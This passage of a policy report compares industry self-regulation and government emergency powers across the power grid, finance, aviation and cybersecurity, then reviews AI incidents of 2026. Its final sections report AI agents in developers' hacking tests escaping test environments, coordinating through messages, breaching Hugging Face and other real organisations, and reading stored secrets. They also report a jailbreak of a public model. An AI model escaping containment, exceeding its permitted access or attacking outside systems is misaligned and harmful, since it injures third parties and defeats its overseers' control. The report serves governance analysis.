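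Responsible Care gave its members some protection for their reputations, even though the studies found no matching fall in pollution. Barnett and King found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company harmed the rest of the industry more than it would have before, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed.

### Grid standards before and after they became binding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) was founded in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. Its standards were voluntary for almost four decades. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force from the two governments traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its power lines and had broken several NERC standards, but NERC could not fine it. The task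 force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, which NERC had been asking Congress to do since the late 1990s.

Congress passed the law in July 2005, the president signed it in August, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. The statute allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. The largest penalties include the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in 2009 over a blackout the year before, and the $10 million that NERC fined an unnamed company in 2019 for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards.

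Most violations lead to no fine. Companies report the majority themselves, and NERC treats most of those as minor. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of compliance, because a rise could mean that companies are complying less or that they are reporting more of their violations.

Outcomes are a better but still rough guide. Trees growing into major transmission lines now rarely cause outages, and North America has not had another blackout on the scale of the one in 2003. But blackouts that large were rare before 2007 too, and the law bound all utilities at once, so nobody can compare them with similar utilities that remained free to ignore the standards.

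Binding rules also help only with the subjects they cover. After a cold spell cut power in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without power. A mandatory cold-weather standard took effect in 2023.

### FINRA's disciplinary record

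FINRA's record shows that a private body will punish the industry that pays for it. In 2018 FINRA barred 386 people from the industry, suspended 472 and expelled 16 firms. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million in compensation to customers. The fine was about 6 percent of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

The best evidence on whether this discipline changes behaviour is less favourable. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another in the industry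 within a year.

FINRA publishes these records, so it knew who the repeat offenders were and still let many of them keep working. The study doesn't show that a government agency would have been stricter, because it doesn't compare these advisers with similar ones supervised only by an agency.

An AI body would find expulsion harder to use than FINRA does. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without much effect on anyone but its owners, staff and customers. If an AI body with a dozen members expelled Google, it would lose much of the industry it was supposed to regulate and much of its own expertise.

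### How well AI developers fit the conditions for success

INPO had four advantages: a shared reputation, few members, a feared regulator and little rivalry over the product. AI developers have some of these.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for the oil industry, partly because an industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members," as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports. This is partly true of AI. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, senators were promoting bills that would also bind OpenAI's competitors. But people can tell AI developers apart more easily than they could nuclear plants, and California sued only OpenAI.

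Evidence from the car industry suggests that a developer shouldn't count on winning customers from a rival's disaster. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

A dozen or so frontier AI developers could watch one another more easily than the 26 utilities that ran US nuclear plants in 2011, because there are fewer of them. But nobody could open a reactor without a licence, whereas a foreign company like Moonshot can release a strong model and take business from developers that follow the rules.

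AI's biggest weakness is that it lacks a regulator developers fear. The electric grid before 2005 is the best evidence that this matters. Utilities depended physically on one another's lines and competed less than companies in most industries, although deregulation was changing that. Even so, FirstEnergy failed to trim trees near its lines, and no one had the authority to punish it for breaking the standards. No US agency has the kind of power over frontier AI that the NRC has over nuclear plants. In June the government used export controls to get Anthropic to disable two models, so developers have some reason to be afraid, but that threat doesn't depend on whether they follow SAFA's rules. It would do more for compliance if SAFA could send a bad audit to an agency that could act on it.

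Rivalry is nearly as serious a problem. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that an INPO for oil would raise antitrust concerns that trouble regulated utilities less, and that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. Both problems are worse in AI. INPO sends one company's engineers into another company's plant, and Google is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers read its training code. SAFA would protect trade secrets by using outside evaluators such as METR, but it would lose some of the pressure of being judged by peers.

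Congress could also copy the insurance arrangement. Under Price-Anderson, reactor owners pay most of their share only after an accident, so no insurer has to price the whole risk in advance. A similar law for AI would make each developer liable for part of its rivals' disasters, which would give them all a financial reason to want strict inspections. It would also make them less willing to admit a careless company to the body, which would be a problem if membership were compulsory.

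King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders." They could study the chemical industry only because federal law made every large factory report its emissions in the same format, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. AI has no equivalent requirement. The new state laws require reports of some serious incidents, but these go to officials and cover too few events to compare developers. Outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether SAFA's members behave better than non-members unless developers also have to publish comparable figures on events such as escapes from test environments.

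## How fast industry bodies and agencies acted in past emergencies

Response time in an emergency is how quickly someone acts against the immediate harm. It is separate from the time it takes to change the rules so that the same thing is less likely to happen again. An agency's slow rulemaking is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it can order a company to stop.

### How US agencies skip ordinary procedure

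A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then waits at least 30 days after publishing the final version before enforcing it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets the agency skip these steps for "good cause", such as when a delay would harm the public. The agency has to give its reasons, and a court can strike down the rule if those reasons are weak.

In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld rules for revoking the licences of foreign pilots whom officials considered a security threat. The government had issued the rules without notice after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected an emergency rule that mainly helped one engine maker about to miss a pollution requirement. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between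 2003 and 2010 without proposing them first, usually citing the good cause exception.

The SEC can act faster still, because Congress gave it specific emergency powers. It can suspend trading in one company's shares for up to 10 business days. In a market emergency it can also change or suspend rules, including FINRA's, for 10 business days and extend the order to 30 calendar days in total. On 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC used this power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in the shares of almost 800 financial companies. By the end of that year the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had said that the agency would probably not do it again.

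Aviation law gives its regulator the strongest emergency power. If the head of the FAA decides that an emergency requires immediate action, he or she can issue an order that binds airlines as soon as it is signed. Airlines can challenge the order in court only after it takes effect.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Two witnesses described the day to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later. Noll (2010), in *Testimony of Eric Noll*, gave an account from the Nasdaq exchange, where Noll was an executive vice president. The SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, described the price movements and the agency's response. Their accounts, with the time of the automatic pause from the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market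 Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Surveillance system flags unusual prices | Nasdaq |
| 2:30 to 2:49 | Four exchanges stop sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that seems to be having technical trouble | Each exchange on its own |
| 2:42 | The Dow Jones index begins a five-minute fall of 573 points | |
| 2:45:28 | Trading in S&P 500 futures pauses automatically for five seconds | Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) |
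| 2:48 | Staff at two exchanges compare alerts | Nasdaq and NYSE Arca |
| 3:16 | All the exchanges join one call | Nasdaq |
| 3:56 | SEC staff join the call as observers | SEC |
| About 4:00 | Exchanges decide to review trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 | Exchanges jointly |
| 6:03 | Nasdaq announces which trades the exchanges will cancel | Exchanges jointly |

An automatic five-second pause in futures trading was probably the most useful action during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. These futures are contracts that traders use to bet on the whole market, and share prices tend to follow them. CME, a private exchange, had programmed its system to stop trading when the next orders would set off a cascade of automatic selling. When trading resumed, the futures price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, according to CME's testimony, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2010). The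 Dow reached its low at 2:47 p.m. and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The order of events doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, although CME had designed it to give buyers time to return.

Other private safeguards may have made things worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, but its rivals kept trading at full speed. Some investigators suspected that orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought the slowdown had helped. Rivals also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca over technical problems that it denied having. Each exchange reported that its own systems had worked as designed, but that meant little for the market as a whole.

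Government-approved circuit breakers, which halt trading on every exchange at once, were not triggered. The first required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and the index was down 9.16 percent at its lowest. Even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered a halt so late in the day. The SEC issued no emergency order, and its staff joined the exchanges' call more than an hour after prices had recovered.

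Some trades had gone through at absurd prices, as low as a penny a share. The exchanges agreed to cancel those at least 60 percent away from the last price before the plunge. This affected 326 securities, and Nasdaq alone cancelled more than 10,400 trades. Every cancelled trade had a party that would have gained from keeping it, so a voluntary arrangement might well have failed. The exchanges could impose the decision because the SEC had already approved rules that let them cancel clearly erroneous trades.

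FINRA acted mostly after the market fell. It cancelled some off-exchange trades and, with the New York Stock Exchange's regulators, interviewed about 20 firms that had been active during the fall. None reported a trading error. On 7 May, FINRA also contacted more than 250 firms to ask how the disruption had affected them.

The industry and the SEC changed the rules unusually quickly. Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and FINRA the following Monday. Within two weeks of the crash, they had proposed a five-minute trading pause for any large company whose share price moved 10 percent in five minutes. The SEC allowed 10 days for comments and approved the rules on 10 June, 35 days after the crash (SEC, 2010). FINRA's ordinary timetable would have taken more than three months. The New York Stock Exchange began applying the rules to five companies the morning after the approval, according to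 the Washington Examiner's *SEC puts in new ‘circuit breaker’ rules* (2010).

The new pauses started before anyone had established what caused the crash. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published their full findings on 1 October, almost five months after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The pause rule was also flawed because a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a set price range before they happen. Exchanges began using it in April 2013, almost three years after the crash, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

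### The volunteers who contained Conficker

Conficker was a computer worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file. Infected computers regularly contacted a list of internet addresses for instructions, so whoever controlled those addresses could command millions of computers. Much of what is known about the response comes from *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report by The Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, based on interviews with 15 members of the volunteer group that fought the worm. The members reviewed a draft, so the report's judgement of their success is partly their own.

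Microsoft released a fix on 23 October 2008 for the flaw that the worm would later exploit. On the evening of 20 November, a monitoring network at the research institute SRI recorded break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000. On 22 November Microsoft urged customers to install the fix, but about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January.

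The first version of the Conficker worm generated 250 new addresses a day. Researchers worked out how it chose them, so they could register the addresses before the worm's author did. During the first two months, a few people did this separately, sometimes one address at a time. A small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 a day with its own money when it asked for help on 28 January 2009 from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*).

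On 3 February, security researchers, ICANN, the FBI and the companies that run .com and other large groups of addresses met in Atlanta, where most of them were already attending a conference. ICANN agreed to waive its registration fees. By 12 February, nine days after the meeting but 83 days after the outbreak, the group controlled every address the worm would generate over the next 10 days.

In late February the malware's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 countries. The volunteers had less than three weeks to enlist the organizations that run each country's addresses. Most agreed, including China's, which had been a worry. Some refused to block names without a court order, and a few thought that blocking them would break their own countries' laws. The group missed two or three addresses in March (the report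 gives both numbers), and nearly a million computers switched to the new version.

On 1 April the group blocked all the addresses and nothing happened. A week later, the worm's author used direct connections between infected computers, which the group could not block, to install software that tricked people into paying for fake virus protection. The worm never launched the attack on internet infrastructure that experts had feared. Nearly everyone interviewed gave the group at least some of the credit, but The Rendon Group reports that the worm's author didn't seem to have tried very hard.

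The volunteers succeeded where they controlled the technology. A company that runs .com can block a .com address without asking the worm's author or the owners of infected computers. But millions of owners and their internet providers had to act to clean the infected computers, and the group could not make them. A year after the outbreak, the first two versions of the worm were still on at least five million computers. Members also had trouble directing one another. One described the group as a "coalition of the willing" whose members would quit if anyone tried to force them to do something.

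The US government did little to help as an institution. It funded SRI's analysis of the Conficker worm, and members of the group shared information with officials they knew, but the group as a whole received almost nothing in return. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". In May 2009 President Obama criticised the government's "disorganized response". Because no agency took charge, the Conficker case can't be used to compare the group with a competent agency.

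Reforms also followed, without any change in law. By June 2010, ICANN had a formal process for waiving fees during attacks and was collecting an emergency contact for each country's addresses.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed, but it did so later than most other regulators.

The first Boeing 737 MAX to crash, flown by Lion Air, went down off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive because a faulty sensor could cause flight-control software called MCAS to force the plane into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler. The directive required airlines to add instructions for pilots to their flight manuals but let the planes keep flying. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fleet might have as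 many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of the estimate a year later from a congressional committee.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. Events then moved by the day:

- **11 March:** China grounded the plane. The FAA told other countries' regulators that it had sent staff to help investigate, in the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019).
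- **12 March:** The European Union grounded it. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said there was no basis for doing the same in the United States.
- **13 March:** Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane. Within hours the FAA reversed itself, as Miller and Gillies (2019) reported for the Associated Press.

The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts that on the day of the FAA's reversal, President Trump called on the agency to ground all the planes. Boeing says it recommended the same. The FAA said it acted because wreckage and refined satellite data showed similarities between the two crashes. If that evidence was decisive, the agency acted on the day it arrived. But dozens of other regulators had already judged two crashes of a new model in five months to be reason enough to ground it.

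The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) took effect immediately. It barred US airlines from flying the planes anywhere and everyone else from flying them in the United States. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again with passengers. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its licence to operate.

The FAA took three days to respond if the first credible alarm was the Ethiopian crash, and 135 days if it was the Lion Air crash. Counting from the Lion Air crash is harsh, because one crash can have many causes, but the December estimate makes the longer figure hard to dismiss.

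Delegating certification work to Boeing probably contributed to the delay, because the FAA relied on the company for its understanding of MCAS. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about the software. A regulator that depends on a manufacturer for information about a product may not know when to use its power to stop it.

Reform took much longer. The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight-control system before it allowed the planes to return to service on 18 November 2020. Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification that December, more than two years after the first crash.

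### Emergency orders for the power grid

During the Texas freeze of February 2021, a private grid operator and a federal department used different emergency powers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a non-profit, runs most of the state's grid. On 14 February, as extreme cold approached, it asked the US Energy Department to let power plants exceed pollution limits if the grid ran short of power. The department issued an order allowing this the same day.

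As power ran short, ERCOT declared the lowest level of emergency at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February. At 1:20 a.m. it declared the highest and told utilities to start cutting off customers. Power plants kept failing, and at 1:51 a.m. the grid's frequency fell to a dangerous level. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many of the remaining plants could have shut down automatically and blacked out the state for weeks. ERCOT ordered more cuts, and the frequency recovered after about four and a half minutes.

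ERCOT detected the problem, decided what to do and compelled others to act without waiting for a government official. Utilities obeyed because Texas rules and NERC's standards already required them to follow the grid operator's instructions. This is only partly evidence for private governance, because the state oversees ERCOT closely and the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that it counts as part of the government when someone sues it.

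The federal order allowed plants to generate more power, but it didn't help those with frozen equipment or too little gas. Blackouts continued for nearly three days, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm.

The Energy Department sometimes orders an action instead of just permitting it. During the blackout of 14 August 2003, it ordered grid operators to switch on an undersea cable between Connecticut and Long Island. The cable had been idle because its owner had not buried parts of it deeply enough to satisfy Connecticut's permit.

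Both orders relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 provision that predates NERC by more than three decades. When Congress made NERC's standards binding in 2005, it left the power to issue such orders with the government. In 2015 Congress also allowed the energy secretary to issue orders without notice or a hearing if the president declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack or a severe solar storm. These orders last up to 15 days and can be renewed. The secretary can give them to power companies and to NERC itself.

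Congress had practical reasons for not giving NERC these powers. NERC writes its standards in public and puts them to an industry vote. This process usually takes months and could reveal the grid's weaknesses to an attacker. A warning may also rest on classified intelligence. And a private body can't excuse a power plant from pollution law, as the government did in 2021, or override a state permit, as it did in 2003.

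In 2007, government researchers showed that hackers could physically destroy a generator. NERC sent utilities an advisory on how to protect themselves, but it was not binding, and members of Congress complained the next year that many utilities had not followed it. FERC asked for legislation, and NERC itself supported giving the federal government emergency powers.

Those powers can be misused too. In May 2025, days before the owner of a Michigan coal plant planned to close it, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to keep it running, and then renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general objected that there was no emergency.

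### What made some responses faster

The table uses the most favourable reasonable starting point for each emergency clock.

| Case | Emergency clock | Reform clock |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | About 3 minutes from the start of the steepest fall to the automatic pause | 35 days to approve temporary pauses; almost 3 years to start using their replacement |
| Conficker | 9 days from the first joint meeting to blocking all the addresses | Less than 2 years to a formal emergency process at ICANN |
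| 737 MAX | 3 days from the second crash to the grounding | 20 months to repair and clear the planes; 21 months to a new law |
| Texas freeze | Minutes from the highest alert to the first power cuts | About 2 years to a binding winter standard |

The fastest actions followed decisions made beforehand. CME had chosen its trigger long before the crash, and ERCOT's staff had a procedure for cutting demand that utilities already had to obey. An AI body could also agree in advance when developers must pause a model. But CME needed to watch only prices and orders, and ERCOT could read the grid's frequency directly. Nobody has an equally reliable measurement that would show a model is about to become dangerous.

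Whether a body was public or private explains much less of the difference in speed. The FAA had the strongest powers in these cases and took three days to decide to use them. The Conficker group, made up of volunteers with no legal powers, blocked the worm's addresses nine days after first meeting. Legal force made more difference to whom a body could compel. The exchanges could take profits away from unwilling traders, and the FAA could ground every airline's planes. The Conficker group could not make a reluctant registry cooperate or get an infected computer cleaned.

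Supervised industry bodies changed their rules quickly in only one case. The exchanges and FINRA could draft a rule within days because they understood the trading systems and agreed on what to do, and the SEC could make the rule binding on all of them. NERC and FERC have a similar relationship, but the winter standard took about two years.

Four selected cases can't show how often either kind of body responds well. All four are famous and well documented, so they leave out emergencies stopped so early that few people noticed. They also leave out most false alarms, and a body that shuts things down at every alarm would look very fast if judged only on real emergencies. The harms spread at different speeds, and no case compares an agency with an industry body facing the same problem. The response times also depend on the starting date. Conficker's nine days become 83 if counted from the worm's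 first appearance, and the FAA's three days become 135 if counted from the Lion Air crash.

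## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 forced AI companies or officials to act quickly. None was an extreme event, since no one is known to have died, no critical system failed, and the developers could still switch off every model involved. The companies published detailed timelines for some of these incidents, but even basic dates are missing for others.

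### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

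On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department then imposed export controls in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving access to the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not formally ban the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that when Dario Amodei realised that evening that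 the models would have to come down, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

The evidence for such a drastic step looks thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested the technique on other models, much weaker ones could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

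Officials had other reasons to worry. Anthropic had told them it was adding about 50 organizations to the 111 the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A US official also said the government had itself tested the jailbreak. On the public evidence, the incident was closer to a false alarm than a near miss, but officials may have had information they did not share.

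The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said it relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems, and that it might violate the First Amendment. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed within five hours. A threat of prosecution can evidently stop a model quickly, even when the developer thinks the order is wrong and a court might later agree.

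### How Anthropic got its models back

Restoring the models took much longer than removing them. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked two days later. The company believed it had already solved the problem, while CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

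By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks.

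There was no published standard for when Anthropic's fixes would be good enough. Several agency heads had to approve the changes, and people familiar with the talks told Axios that the government still needed a clear process with timelines. Anthropic complained that the order had not followed a transparent statutory procedure, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

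No industry body took part in the talks, as far as public accounts show. Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common method for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

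Anthropic planned to start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and to have a team watch for reports 24 hours a day. Officials could have used such a severity scale on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. But a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores, so outsiders would need to check the results.

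### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The exact date of the request is not public, but on 24 June Sam Altman told staff about the limited launch, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported.

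OpenAI opened the preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies took part, all approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that the arrangement kept useful tools from the people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after CAISI had done more testing and OpenAI's experts had met officials.

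People disagreed even about what had ended the restriction. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Trump's June order supports the official's legal point because it rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models to an order with a 90-minute deadline, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

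The process was improvised in this case too. Fortune (2026) noted that the vetting framework Trump's order called for did not exist yet. OpenAI also could not see Anthropic's negotiations, so it could not learn from them what officials would accept.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

While officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI was losing control of tests inside its research systems. It had given AI agents hacking problems in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents could download software only through an internal server.

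OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May, when agents began leaving messages for one another on that server. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the server to access the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access around that time.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the server to move through OpenAI's network, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server crashed on 4 July. The next day OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and began fixing the flaws. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

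The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in and copy private data and code. Once they could run commands there, they gained high-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, although test versions of Sol also took part.

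### Who noticed and how long containment took

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and staff removed the attackers and rebuilt the damaged servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week" but gives no exact time for it or for the end of containment.

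Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 events within hours. OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions for security work. An industry body could arrange such access in advance, so that victims would not have to look for a usable model during an attack.

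Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI did not mention telling any government agency.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, before it learned of its own role in the incident. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were now attacking the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, and one solved its assigned hacking problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

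On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It stopped all use and training of the main model on 25 July and shut down one last related version on 29 July. Neither company has said that a government ordered any of these steps.

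OpenAI's response time depends heavily on which alarm starts the clock:

| First alarm | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
|---|---|
| Internal team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | About 54 days |
| Security tool flags agents in the network, 27 June | 22 days |
| Security tool flags the attack on OpenAI's systems, 19 July | 5.5 hours |

The 27 June alert is the fairest point from which to measure OpenAI's response, because staff investigated it and knew that agents were behind it. OpenAI took the server offline eight days later, but this kept the agents off the internet for less than three days. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, in a passage that Fortune (2026) also quoted.

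It is less clear what managers knew. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the agents' messages. The New York Times report of dismissed staff warnings suggests otherwise, but both accounts could be true if the warnings concerned security in general. Either way, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses OpenAI's own report to show that some employees had seen the behaviour well before July.

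Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were calling for it to release more details (Forlini, 2026). The technical report came out on 26 August. OpenAI chose the outside reviewers itself. It hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the models' behaviour. The safety committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026).

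Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent when its models breached his company's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the breach would still raise questions about liability and disclosure. California sued OpenAI over the breach in November.

### Intrusions during tests by other developers

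OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. It notified an outside testing partner and contacted the organizations on 27 July, then disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

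The testing partner built the environments for these exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In one case Claude published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The public repository's automated security removed the package after about an hour, with no information that an AI developer was involved. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

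Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking for incidents, but it started late. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its search had missed. That incident had happened in January, more than seven months before Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic then broadened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

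Quick disclosure is useful for warning others, but Anthropic's first explanation of the cause also proved too generous. In July the company called the incidents mainly operational failures and accepted that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. Anthropic gave METR broad access for an independent investigation and allowed employees to share confidential information.

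On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Unlike Anthropic's partner, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the test took place in July and caused no harm.

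Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Reliable dates for the intrusions are missing, so it is impossible to say how long either company took to disclose them or stop its tests.

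By early December no government was publicly known to have penalised Anthropic, Meta or Google for these intrusions, although the FTC's investigation of several AI companies could still lead to action. By contrast, the government effectively forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak with no known victim. There is a reasonable case for treating the cases differently, because hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, while the developers controlled the test models and could stop the tests themselves. But nobody outside the companies could check that they had stopped everything they needed to.

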